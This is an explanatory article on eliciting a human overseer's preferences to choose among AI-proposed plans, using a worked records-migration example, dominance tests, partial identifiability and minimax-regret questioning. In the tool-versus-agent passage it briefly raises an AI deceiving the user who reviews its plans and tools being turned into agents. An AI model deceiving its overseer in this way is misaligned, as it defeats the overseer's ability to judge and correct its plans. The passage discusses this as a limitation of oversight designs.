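# Eliciting human preferences over AI-proposed plans without specifying the full reward

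## Choosing among proposed plans when the reward is incomplete

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions, usually so that an adviser or a computer program can recommend a decision. It applies to AI whenever a system proposes several plans and a person, the *overseer*, chooses one. The overseer may understand the plans and still be unable to write down everything they care about in a form that a computer could use to rank them.

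Choosing a plan often doesn't require a complete statement of the person's preferences. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gave two reasons. Some outcomes cannot occur in the situation at hand, so preferences about them don't affect the choice. Other preferences do affect it, but so little that learning them isn't worth the effort. Without these, a few questions may be enough to learn the rest.

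### Four plans for moving a company's records

Suppose a company must move its customer records from an old computer system to a new one, and an AI system proposes four ways to do it. Each proposed course of action is a *plan*. The AI also predicts how fast each plan would move the records, how reliably the records would survive, and how well the plan would protect customers' privacy. Measurable aspects of a plan's outcome, like these, are its *features*. A higher score on any feature is always better.

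| Plan | Speed | Reliability | Privacy | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 + 4R + 6P |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 + 7R + 6P |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 + 4R + 6P |
| D | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 + 5R + 7P |

The last column depends on each feature's *weight*, which is the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the plan's value. Speed has a weight of 1. The overseer thinks that a point of reliability is worth between half a point and two points of speed, so reliability's weight, R, lies between 0.5 and 2. The overseer is even less precise about privacy, whose weight, P, could be anything from 0 to 3.

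To get the value of a plan, one multiplies each feature score by its weight and adds up the results. For a plan x with feature scores x₁, x₂, … xₙ and weights w₁, w₂, … wₙ:

V(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A rule like this, which scores every outcome by how good the overseer considers it, is called a *reward function*, or a utility function in decision analysis. As long as the overseer cares about speed, we can set its weight to 1, because only the ratios between the weights affect how the plans rank. Doubling all three weights, for example, would double the value of every plan and leave their order the same.

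The formula assumes that a point of privacy is worth the same whether the move is fast or slow. The example also leaves out chance. In the lecture slides *CSC2534 Lecture3*, Boutilier separates decisions that lead to a probability distribution over outcomes from the simpler case in which a person chooses an outcome directly, as the company does here. With a weighted sum, though, uncertainty changes the arithmetic only slightly, because average scores replace known ones.

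What would a wrong choice cost? Say the overseer's true weights are R = 2 and P = 1. Then A is worth 22, B 25, C 18 and D 19, and an overseer who followed A would lose 3 points compared with the best plan on the list. That loss is the *regret* of A:

regret(x) = (highest value of any available plan) − V(x)

If R is 0.5 and P stays at 1, A is worth 16 and B is worth 14.5, so the overseer would regret choosing B. Nobody in the company knows which of these cases is real. The overseer therefore needs a rule that works without exact weights, such as minimax regret, which picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest.

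Real plans often have to handle events along the way, such as a disk failing or a test copy turning out to be corrupt. A plan that specifies what to do in every situation is a *policy*, and the usual mathematical model for it is the Markov decision process. The model consists of a set of possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Each policy has a visit frequency f(s, a), which is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use the fact that a policy's value is the sum of r(s, a) × f(s, a) over all states and actions. This is the same weighted sum as in the table, with visit frequencies in place of feature scores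 and rewards in place of weights, though it can have far more terms.

### Why the overseer cannot just write the reward down

In the company's case two numbers are unknown, and Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why people like the overseer find it hard to decide on them directly.

People can usually tell good states from bad ones, but a planner needs to know how much better one state is than another, and decision analysts have long recognised that people find this extremely difficult to quantify. Doctors have tried to measure patients' utilities for decades. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) point to well-documented cases in which different techniques gave very different results for the same person. Patients need training before they can answer at all, and even then a significant percentage give inconsistent answers.

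A complete reward function also requires many values to be assessed, even for a small problem. In one of Regan and Boutilier's test problems, two servers share three units of computing resources, and there are three levels of demand. This problem has 90 states and 10 actions, so a complete reward function needs 900 numbers. Chajewska and her colleagues studied a decision about prenatal testing in which a woman's utility could depend on five attributes: the type of test, the condition of the fetus, whether she knows that condition, whether she loses the pregnancy, and whether she can have a later pregnancy. After they removed the impossible and very unlikely combinations, more than 70 outcomes remained.

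A person has to make fewer judgements if the utility function is a sum of smaller functions, each covering only some of the attributes. In the prenatal case, such a function needs 27 numbers, though 27 careful judgements still make for a long interview, and people get tired. Regan and Boutilier's *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* also exploits rewards that split into a sum of independent parts.

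The last reason is that, in a decision that unfolds over time, people tend to confuse the immediate reward of a state with its long-term value. A state can seem good only because it makes other good states reachable. The overseer of the records project might call a finished test copy "very good", though the copy is valuable only because it makes a safe move more likely. If the overseer gives the copy a high reward and the planner also counts the reward for the safe move, the planner counts the same benefit twice and may favour plans that produce test copies for their own sake.

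An AI system usually cannot learn a user's rewards just by observing the world. It can learn from data how often disks fail, and what it learns will hold for most companies. But rewards differ between users, and nobody can observe them directly except in a few settings with objective measures of performance. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction" of the literature on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards.

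Another option is to use the same reward function for everybody. Clinicians often adopted a single "universal" utility function for all patients, and one result was the recommendation that all women over 35 have prenatal testing. Chajewska and her colleagues objected that such advice is rarely suitable for all women. In their model, the best course of action depended heavily on how a woman felt about the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome and about the risk of miscarriage, which testing increases. Patients differed in these preferences, but the universal function applied the same weights to everyone.

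### Where the approach comes from

The older tradition is decision analysis, whose standard tool for measuring utilities is a hypothetical bet. In a *standard gamble* the analyst takes three outcomes that the person ranks as best, middle and worst. The person may have the middle outcome for certain, or else a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The theory holds that at some value of p the person will be indifferent, and at that point

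u(middle) = p × u(best) + (1 − p) × u(worst)

With the best outcome set at 1 and the worst at 0, the utility of the middle one is p. In the medical version, the analyst asks a patient to imagine a health condition and a pill that will cure it with probability p and otherwise cause a painless death. Would the patient take it? The analyst changes p and asks again until the answer changes. A patient who can't decide at 90 percent has a utility of 0.9 for living with the condition. Each outcome requires a series of questions, and the person's answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, which the questions are designed to find. Chajewska and her colleagues also cite research in which the final number depended on the order of the probabilities the analyst tried.

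In their 2000 paper, they no longer tried to elicit a complete utility function. They began with a probability distribution over what a new patient might want, which medical centres could estimate from their databases of earlier patients. At each step, their program works out the best course of action given what it knows, then asks the question with the highest value of information, meaning the largest expected improvement in the decision. It may well move on to another outcome before it has precisely measured how the patient values the first. It stops when the patient's expected loss from following the current recommendation falls below a threshold set in advance. Regan and Boutilier later used the idea of asking only about what matters in Markov decision processes, but they worked with the worst case instead of a probability distribution.

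In robotics, similar research grew out of problems with demonstrations. A robot can try to infer a reward function by watching a person do a task, but this works only if the person does it nearly as well as possible. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, observes that people rarely do, because remote control is awkward, a robot arm has many joints to manage at once, and human attention is limited. Since it is easier to judge which of two drives is better than to drive well, he had people compare the robot's trajectories (its recorded or simulated movements) and inferred the reward function from their choices.

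The idea of an AI that offers plans to a human owes much to a 2012 argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. His model was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky proposed that a far more powerful AI could work in the same way. An "agent" calculates which action does best on some measure and carries it out, while a "tool" makes the same calculation but reports the action, its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky thought the tool was much safer, since people would keep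 the decision and the program would have no reason to mislead them.

Some commenters under the post doubted that the distinction between tools and agents would last, because tools are fairly easy to turn into agents and agents have an advantage in speed. A more immediate problem for the overseer choosing among four plans is that the proposal includes no way to rank them. Google Maps can rank routes because drivers mostly agree on what makes a route good, but nobody has supplied such a measure for the company's records, or for most decisions important enough to need an overseer. When Karnofsky's driver dislikes a route and changes the settings, the driver is already eliciting preferences by hand and without guidance.

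A forum commenter who signs as Eli sketched a fuller design in which the user states a goal in ordinary language and the system asks follow-up questions wherever the request is unclear. The system then generates hundreds of plans or more, ranks them with a model of what the user would like, and lets the user explore how the best ones would play out. Eli acknowledged that if the model lacks an important preference, a plan that includes something abhorrent can still rank highly, and the system will not flag the problem. Eli also acknowledged that the design does not protect a user whom the AI is trying to deceive, or one who cannot judge the plan even with honest help.

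### Kinds of question

The company's AI could ask the overseer several kinds of questions, which differ in how hard they are to answer and in what the answers reveal about R and P.

The simplest question is whether a single weight is above some bound, such as "Is a point of privacy worth at least 1.5 points of speed?" If P, the value of a point of privacy in points of speed, is known to lie between 0 and 3, a yes narrows the range to 1.5 to 3 and a no narrows it to 0 to 1.5. Either answer halves the range. Regan and Boutilier built their method on questions of this form, in which the user says only whether a reward r(s, a) is at least some number b. Answering yes or no takes less effort than naming the number, and an analyst can recast the question as a standard gamble for people who dislike thinking in points. Even "I'm not sure" is useful, since it suggests that the true value is close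 to b.

In a trade-off question, the overseer weighs one feature against another, as in "Would you give up one point of reliability to gain one point of privacy?" A yes means that P is at least as large as R, but not how large either is. The question mentions only the features that change, and the overseer can assume speed is equal on both sides. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) uses a similar format, in which people compare items with only a few attributes filled in, and notes that this is common practice in decision analysis. This format is convenient for the person, but finding the best question takes a lot of computation because it requires searching through a great many combinations of attributes.

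The AI can also describe two complete outcomes, which need not come from any proposed plan, and ask which is better. Suppose one imaginary move scores 6 for speed, 6 for reliability and 5 for privacy, and another scores 5, 5 and 7. The first is worth 6 + 6R + 5P and the second 5 + 5R + 7P, so if the overseer prefers the second, 2P must be greater than 1 + R. People make such comparisons whenever they shop, but they have to keep every feature in mind at once.

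Finally, the overseer can compare whole plans by saying whether they would rather follow C or D. Subtracting one formula from the other gives 2 − R − P, so a preference for C means that R and P add up to less than 2. In the example, this is no harder than comparing two outcomes, since three scores describe each plan. Comparing policies is harder. Regan and Boutilier call it cognitively demanding, because a policy covers situations that may never come up. But they also see an advantage in comparing policies directly, which is that the person judges the whole course of events and so does not confuse immediate reward with long-term value.

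Showing the person a trajectory, one way things might go, is more manageable. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, note that robot operators often face questions about trajectories instead of policies, and they developed a way to convert a good question about policies into one about trajectories. But a trajectory may contain a lot of irrelevant detail. Regan and Boutilier suggest a summary that counts the events that matter. For the company, the summary might be "two hours offline, no lost records, one outside contractor with access to customer files".

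Bıyık also used richer formats than a choice between two options: people picked the best of many trajectories, ranked several, or indicated on a scale how strongly they preferred one trajectory to another. He finds that each answer to a comparison generally carries little information, and these formats help make up for that. In the records example, a plain choice between two outcomes or two plans gives the AI one inequality in R and P, just as a bound or a trade-off does, and so rules out some combinations of weights.

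## When partial information about the reward settles the choice

Each answer from the overseer rules out some reward functions, and the rest form the *feasible set*. In the records example, a reward function consists of two numbers, R and P, so the feasible set is a rectangle in which R runs from 0.5 to 2 and P from 0 to 3. The overseer's true weights are one point in this rectangle. If the same plan is best everywhere in the rectangle, nobody has to find that point.

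### Comparing two plans

To compare two plans, one subtracts the value of one from the value of the other. For plans x and y,

V(x) − V(y) = w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)

Plan x is certain to be at least as good as plan y exactly when this sum is zero or positive for all weights in the feasible set. If it is negative for some of those weights, the overseer might prefer y.

For A and B, the difference is 3 − 3R. P drops out because both plans score 6 for privacy. A is better if R is below 1 and B if R is above 1, and the overseer's range for R includes values on both sides of 1. Asking about privacy therefore could not help the overseer choose between A and B, however many questions the AI asked.

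A scores 4 more than C whatever the weights are, because the two plans differ only in speed. A's lead over D is 6 − R − P. D scores higher than A on both reliability and privacy, so A's lead is smallest when those features count the most, at R = 2 and P = 3. A is still ahead by 1 there, so the company can drop D without knowing what privacy is worth.

Each of C and D is *dominated*, meaning that some other plan beats it under every reward function in the feasible set. Salo and Hämäläinen point out in *Preference Programming*, a review of decision methods for incomplete preferences, that further statements cannot reverse dominance. New answers only shrink the feasible set, and if A beats D everywhere in the rectangle, it also beats D in any part of it.

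A more obvious test is to compare the range of values that each plan could have. Drynan (1988), in *Determining Statistical Dominance by Linear Programming*, notes that this comparison can prove dominance but cannot rule it out. If one option's lowest value is above the other's highest, the first option dominates, but it may also dominate when the ranges overlap. Over the rectangle, A is worth between 10 and 34 points and D between 4.5 and 33, so the ranges overlap almost completely. This overlap doesn't show that the choice is open, because comparing ranges sets A's value under one set of weights against D's value under another, and only one set can be true.

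### Testing a whole list of plans

With two unknown weights, one can check the comparisons by hand. For larger problems, the usual tool is a *linear program*, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the unknowns must satisfy linear inequalities. To test A against D, the program minimises 6 − R − P subject to 0.5 ≤ R ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ P ≤ 3. The minimum of a linear formula over a rectangle is always at a corner. A's lead at the four corners is 5.5, 2.5, 4 and 1, so its smallest lead is 1.

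Linear programs suit this problem because many statements people make about their preferences are linear inequalities. Salo and Hämäläinen's examples include statements that one weight is larger than another, that one is at least some multiple of another, and that one lies in a certain interval. Together, these inequalities always produce a *convex* feasible set, in which the straight line between any two points stays inside the set. A statement like "the most important attribute is either cost or quality" may leave a set that is not convex, but a program can still divide it into convex pieces and run the test on each.

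Decision analysts were already studying how far such incomplete statements could go in the 1980s. Hazen (1986), in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, asked whether a person's statements are consistent, whether they imply that one outcome is better than another, and whether a particular outcome could be the best of all. The last two questions lead to two further definitions:

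- A *necessarily optimal* plan is best under every reward function in the feasible set. To find out whether A is necessarily optimal, one runs the program above against each rival in turn. A passes if its smallest lead is never negative.
- A *possibly optimal* plan is best under at least one reward function in the feasible set. This takes a different program, because the plan has to beat all its rivals under the same weights.

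Drynan wrote out the program for possible optimality. It searches for the weights that make the plan's lead over its closest rival as large as possible. If the largest lead is positive, the plan is the best choice for somebody whose preferences fit the overseer's statements. If it is negative, the plan is never best. Drynan's original problem was about unknown probabilities, but he noted that the unknowns could equally be the weights that a person gives to different goals. For the four plans, the results are:

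| Plan | Largest lead over its closest rival | Weights at which this happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | R = 0.5 | Possibly optimal |
| B | 3 | R = 2 | Possibly optimal |
| C | −4 | R = 0.5, P = 0 (among others) | Never best |
| D | −2 | R = 1, P = 3 | Never best |

Neither A nor B is necessarily optimal, but one question would settle the choice, "Is a point of reliability worth more than a point of speed?" A yes puts R between 1 and 2, which makes B necessarily optimal, and a no makes A necessarily optimal. Either way, P could still be anything from 0 to 3.

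A plan may never be best even though no single rival dominates it. Suppose the AI adds a compromise plan, E, that scores 6.5 for speed, 5 for reliability and 6 for privacy. A's lead over E is 1.5 − R, so E beats A when R is above 1.5. B's lead over E is 2R − 1.5, so E beats B when R is below 0.75. Neither A nor B dominates E, but E never beats both at once, and at best it scores half a point less than the better of the two. A coin toss between A and B is better than E under any weights in the rectangle, because its average scores are 6.5, 5.5 and 6.

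Checking rivals one at a time can therefore leave useless plans on the list. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, first describe potential optimality as a one-at-a-time check, which E would pass. They also give a version that considers all the rivals together, which E would fail. They call the two versions equivalent, but E is a counterexample.

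*Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors* (Toffano and Wilson, 2022) shows that, for important classes of preference models, the smallest list that is as good as the original consists of the plans that are strictly better than all others under at least one set of weights. In the records example, that list is A and B.

A linear program can also help to produce a proof that the overseer can check by hand. A's lead over D, for instance, can be rewritten as

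6 − R − P = (2 − R) + (3 − P) + 1

The overseer has said that R is at most 2 and P is at most 3, so neither expression in parentheses can be negative, and the total is at least 1. Ha and Haddawy prove that whenever a person's statements imply that one option is at least as good as another, one can derive this in the same way, by adding up non-negative multiples of those statements.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses this idea to discard options without asking about them. Once a person has ranked some options, the differences between them are the known facts, and a linear program searches for a combination of these differences that accounts for the top option's lead over another. If it finds one, the top option is at least as good as the other under every set of non-negative weights that fits the ranking. In the transplant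 application, allowing a small margin of error would have eliminated no more options than the exact test did.

The same comparisons work for policies, with rewards as the unknowns and visit frequencies as the scores. Regan and Boutilier describe the feasible rewards with linear inequalities, so comparing two given policies still takes only one linear program. Checking every corner of the feasible set would be impractical, because if each of the 900 rewards in their server problem has a lower and an upper bound, there are 2⁹⁰⁰ corners. Proving that a policy is necessarily optimal is harder than comparing two policies, because it must be compared with every policy the model allows. But knowing how actions lead from one state to another helps, since rough bounds on the rewards can be enough to show that whole regions of the state space are worse than others.

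### Facts about the reward that cannot affect the choice

The particular scores of plans A and B make P irrelevant to comparing them. Other facts about a reward function are irrelevant for more general reasons, and the overseer never needs to supply them.

The simplest case is adding a constant, such as 10 points, to the value of every plan, which leaves the differences between plans the same. If the constant is added to a reward given at every step, though, the differences stay the same only when the plans are equally long. Suppose A takes three days, B takes five, and the reward increases by one point per day. A gains 3 points and B gains 5. If R is 0.8, A led by only 0.6 before the change, so B would now come out ahead just because it takes longer.

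Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also doesn't change the ranking, as when all three weights doubled. The scale matters only when someone compares points with something outside the reward function, such as the burden of asking another question.

A less obvious case is *potential-based shaping*, which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

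Here Φ assigns a number to every state, with zero for states where the plan ends, and γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is 5 for having a finished test copy of the records and 0 for every other state. A plan gains 5 points when it reaches the test copy and loses them when it moves on, so its total doesn't change. In general, the additions cancel except for −Φ(start), which is the same for every plan that starts from the same state. If an overseer instead gave test copies a high reward, the plan would keep the points, and the bonus would distort the choice.

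Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the complete set of changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policies the same. This set includes shaping but is much larger. For example, making a bad action worse by any amount doesn't change which action is best. Finding the optimal policy therefore doesn't require knowing exactly how bad the alternatives are.

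### What the answers leave undetermined

A reward function is *partially identifiable* if even an unlimited amount of some kind of data would leave several candidates. Skalse and colleagues ask when this is harmless. Let f(r) be the data that an overseer with reward function r would produce, and let g(r) be what the program has to work out, such as the best plan. The data are sufficient if, for any two reward functions,

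f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂)

Partial information about the reward settles the choice only if all reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same decision. For example, if the overseer says that R is above 1, infinitely many combinations of weights remain possible, but B is the best plan under all of them.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, usually on the assumption that they choose better actions more often. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why this cannot recover the whole reward function. Behaviour in a given state depends only on how much better one action is than another, so raising the value of every action there by the same amount leaves behaviour unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem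 that reward functions that differ only by shaping are indistinguishable, however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also gives no information about rewards for events that the optimal policy never reaches.

Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons can reveal more than behaviour does, depending on what people compare and what mistakes they make. If people compare short pieces of trajectories and make random mistakes according to a standard formula, unlimited data would identify the reward of every possible transition. Perfect answers would reveal only the order of the options. Under the formula, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the error rate also shows how far apart the options are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes and on having infinite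 data, so it does not justify preferring overseers who make more mistakes.

When plans involve chance, knowing only how the overseer ranks the outcomes may not settle the choice. Suppose the overseer ranks losing no records above losing a few, and losing a few above losing all of them. Values of 10, 6 and 0 points fit this ranking, and so do 10, 2 and 0. One plan is certain to lose a few records, while another has an even chance of losing none or all, which is worth 5 points on average. The certain loss is better under the first set of values and worse under the second. Comparisons between gambles, like those in the standard gamble, can separate the two cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that a full set of comparisons between gambles on trajectories determines the reward except for its scale, a form of shaping and the rewards for unreachable transitions. None of these affects which policy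 is optimal as long as the environment stays the same.

If the environment changes, facts about the reward that didn't matter before may start to matter. Suppose a copying step succeeds half the time, and the overseer's reward is 10 for success and −10 for failure. The average reward is zero, so a program that needs only average rewards could learn a reward of zero for both outcomes. If new equipment raises the success rate to 90 percent, the true average becomes 8, but the learned reward function still gives zero. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the probabilities of the next state have changed, the old data may place essentially no limit on the average reward. Their result applies to rewards that depend on the next state. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

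Adding a plan can have a similar effect. Suppose the AI proposes plan F, which scores 4 for speed, 4 for reliability and 9 for privacy. A's lead over F is 4 − 3P, so F is better than A if P is above 4/3. The choice of plan may now depend on the value of privacy, which did not affect the choice between A and B.

### Measuring how much is missing

Skalse and colleagues' test gives only a yes or a no. If one reward function in the feasible set leads to a different decision, the data fail, even if the wrong decision would cost almost nothing. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, replaced the test with a measurement. They define a loss L(r, x), the cost of giving answer x when the true reward function is r. For any answer, one can find the largest loss over the feasible set. They choose the answer for which this largest loss is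 smallest, and call the loss that remains the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use:

uninformativeness = minₓ maxᵣ L(r, x)

When the answer is a plan and the loss is regret, this is the minimax regret rule, which the overseer can also use to choose a plan when none is necessarily optimal. Lazzati and Metelli developed their algorithm for a different purpose, to estimate how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value over the feasible set. The midpoint is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, which is half the width of the range.

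In the records example, A's lead over B is between −3 and 1.5, so the best estimate is −0.75, with an error of at most 2.25. A's lead over D is between 1 and 5.5, so the best estimate is 3.25, with the same maximum error. How much more information the overseer needs depends on how they will use it. Their answers leave equal uncertainty about the size of the two leads, but the overseer can already choose A over D because that lead is positive across its whole range, while either A or B could still be the better plan.

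Lazzati and Metelli tried their method on a toy problem. An imaginary person, Alice, values the items along a three-lane road: 0.7 for a ball, 0.1 for a square and 0.2 for a triangle. The program had to estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. It had only six pieces of feedback consistent with her values: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The correct answer was 0.39, but the feedback was consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. The program therefore estimated the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

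Many existing methods would have picked one reward function from the feasible set and treated it as true. Here, that could have led to an error of about 1.64, twice as large, with no warning. The experiment only illustrates the method, since a computer generated the feedback and the program knew exactly how both policies would behave.

### What the result depends on

Once a plan is proved necessarily optimal, the overseer can adopt it without answering any more questions. For their version of this proof, Ha and Haddawy assume that there is a finite list of options, that the probabilities of each option's outcomes are fully specified, that the utility function has a known form, and that the person can supply comparisons. An overseer choosing among an AI's plans would have to make the same four assumptions.

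*The features are the right ones.* A weighted sum ignores anything it leaves out. A's lead over D can be as small as 1 point, so an unlisted advantage of D worth more than that could reverse the result. The form of the sum matters too, but it can be more flexible than in the example. Ha and Haddawy also allow combinations of features, as when privacy is worth more if the move is reliable. The tests still work because the value remains linear in the unknown weights, but n features now need 2ⁿ − 1 weights, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

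The test assumes that the AI's predictions are correct. If the AI has overstated A's speed by more than 1 point, D could again be the better plan. Salo and Hämäläinen describe methods that accept a range for each score as well as for each weight. If no weight is negative, the overseer can give the favoured plan its lowest plausible scores and its rivals their highest, and repeat the test.

These tests assume that people's answers are true. Contradictory answers leave the feasible set empty, which a linear program can detect. This check should come first, because every plan counts as necessarily optimal when the set is empty. False but consistent answers are harder to detect. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that how often people choose one option over another is not enough to separate what they value from what they pay attention to and what they favour by default, so collecting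 more answers of the same kind would not help.

*The list of plans is fixed.* If a new plan such as F is added, D is still worse than A, but the new plan can invalidate the certificate for A or B. Removing plans can also matter. If A turned out to be impossible, B would still be better than both C and D. But if B were impossible too, the company would have to return to the plans it had rejected, and the choice between C and D depends on whether R and P add up to more than 2, which nobody has asked the overseer.

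## Limiting the worst-case loss, and the questions this selects

The company may have to start moving its records before the overseer has said enough to settle the choice. As long as R could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, both A and B are possibly optimal, so choosing either could be a mistake. The overseer can still compare how bad each mistake could be.

### Maximum regret

A plan's regret, the value lost by not following the best plan, depends on the true reward function r, so we can write it as regret(x, r). Since nobody knows r, one looks for the reward function in the feasible set that makes this loss as large as possible. The result is the plan's *maximum regret*, MR(x). The lowest maximum regret that any plan achieves is the *minimax regret*, MMR:

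MR(x) = maxᵣ regret(x, r)

MMR = minₓ MR(x)

The minimax regret rule picks the plan that achieves this minimum. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) uses "regret" to measure what a user could lose because the program advising them is uncertain about their preferences.

Another cautious rule, *maximin*, looks at each plan's value instead of its regret. It picks the plan whose worst possible value is highest:

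maxₓ minᵣ V(x, r)

For the four plans, the calculations give:

| Plan | Worst possible value | Maximum regret | Weights at which regret is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | R = 2 |
| B | 8.5 | 1.5 | R = 0.5 |
| C | 6 | 7 | R = 2 |
| D | 4.5 | 7 | R = 2, P = 0 |

Maximin picks A and minimax regret picks B. Every plan has its worst value at R = 0.5 and P = 0, so maximin compares the plans only under those weights, where A scores higher, and leaves out the case where reliability matters more. Minimax regret covers both cases. It picks B because choosing B can lose at most 1.5 points relative to A, while choosing A can lose up to 3 relative to B.

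Maximin is also a poor guide to whether the overseer should answer more questions. If the overseer says that P is at least 1.5, the worst value of A rises from 10 to 19, but the company is no closer to knowing whether A is better than B. Minimax regret stays at 1.5, which means that if the company chose B today, knowing the overseer's preferences perfectly could have gained it at most 1.5 points. If it considers that too little to worry about, it can stop asking.

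### Finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret

One can fill in the table by hand for four plans and two unknown weights, but a Markov decision process may have hundreds of unknown rewards and far too many policies to list. Regan and Boutilier showed in 2009 how to apply minimax regret to such problems.

A policy can be represented by its visit frequencies, f, so that its value is the weighted sum r · f. For the frequencies to be consistent, the expected number of visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted visits arriving from other states. These conditions are linear equations, so a computer can search through all policies without listing them.

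The feasible rewards form a *polytope*, a flat-sided region like the rectangle of possible values for R and P, but usually with many more dimensions.

The search for the best policy then becomes a game against an imaginary adversary. The planner chooses a policy f. The adversary, who can see f, chooses the reward function r from the polytope and a rival policy g, so as to make the planner's loss as large as possible:

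MMR = min over f of [ max over g and r of (r · g − r · f) ]

The planner cannot prepare for every possible reply because there are too many. Regan and Boutilier therefore use *constraint generation*, which alternates between two smaller problems to build a short list of the replies that matter.

The *master problem* finds the policy that does best against the replies on the list so far. If the list contains pairs of rival policies and reward functions, (g₁, r₁), (g₂, r₂) and so on, it looks for the policy f with the smallest number δ such that

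rᵢ · gᵢ − rᵢ · f ≤ δ for every pair on the list

This is an ordinary linear program. The *subproblem* then searches for the adversary's reply that makes f's regret largest. If this regret is greater than δ, the algorithm adds the new reply to the list and solves the master problem again. If not, f has the smallest possible maximum regret.

In the company example, suppose the list starts with one case, R = 0.5, where A is the best plan, so the master problem picks A. The adversary then finds R = 2, where B beats A by 3 points, and the program adds this case to the list. Over these two cases, A's largest regret is 3 and B's is 1.5, so the master problem now picks B. The worst case for B is R = 0.5, which is already on the list, so the search ends.

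The program can also stop early with bounds on the true minimax regret. Until the search is complete, δ is a lower bound, because the list leaves out some cases. The adversary's latest result gives the true maximum regret of the current policy, which is an upper bound.

Some of the policies this method considers choose their actions at random, which can lower the maximum regret. Suppose the company followed A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The average scores for speed, reliability and privacy would each be 6, and the average loss would be at most 1 point instead of 1.5. But if the company ended up following A, it could still lose 3 points. An overseer may not want to make an important decision at random, so the rest of the example considers only single plans.

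### Two rules for choosing the next question

If the maximum regret is too high, the program needs to ask the overseer a question. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions about whether a reward r(s, a) is at least b, where b is the midpoint of the reward's current range. The program then only has to choose which reward to ask about.

One rule, *halve largest gap*, picks the reward with the widest range, or gap:

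Δ(s, a) = (highest feasible value of r(s, a)) − (lowest feasible value of r(s, a))

The other rule, *current solution*, also considers how much the reward contributes to the policies in question. These are the planner's policy f and the adversary's policy g, which the program has just computed. It picks the reward with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Δ(s, a) × the larger of f(s, a) and g(s, a)

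If neither policy ever takes action a in state s, the score is zero, and the program doesn't ask about that reward however wide its range is.

Both rules came from earlier work on choosing products with many options, such as rental cars. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues explain in *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems* why it makes sense to focus on the current plan and its rival. If an answer raises the lowest possible value of something in the current plan, or lowers the highest possible value of something in the rival, the rival's largest possible lead usually shrinks. The opposite answer leaves that lead unchanged, though the minimax regret may still fall because another plan has become a better choice.

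The halve-largest-gap rule has the stronger guarantee. With n unknown numbers, n questions are enough to halve every gap, which also halves the upper limit on regret. Boutilier and colleagues prove that no other rule reduces regret faster in the worst case. But the guarantee can require many questions. With 150 unknowns, reducing the limit to an eighth of its original size would take 450.

### How many questions the experiments needed

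Current solution did much better than this in practice. Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random decision problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. Current solution reduced the maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, which means the policy it found was provably optimal. The rewards were still quite uncertain at that point, with 67.8 percent of the total length of their ranges remaining. Halve largest gap reduced the remaining length to 15.6 percent, but much of the extra information had no bearing on the choice of policy.

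In the server problem, the program asked about only 12 percent of the 900 rewards. It asked about 68 percent when Regan and Boutilier used maximin instead of minimax regret to guide the questions. Maximin policies maximize value under the lowest feasible rewards, so they are a less reliable guide to which rewards could change the decision.

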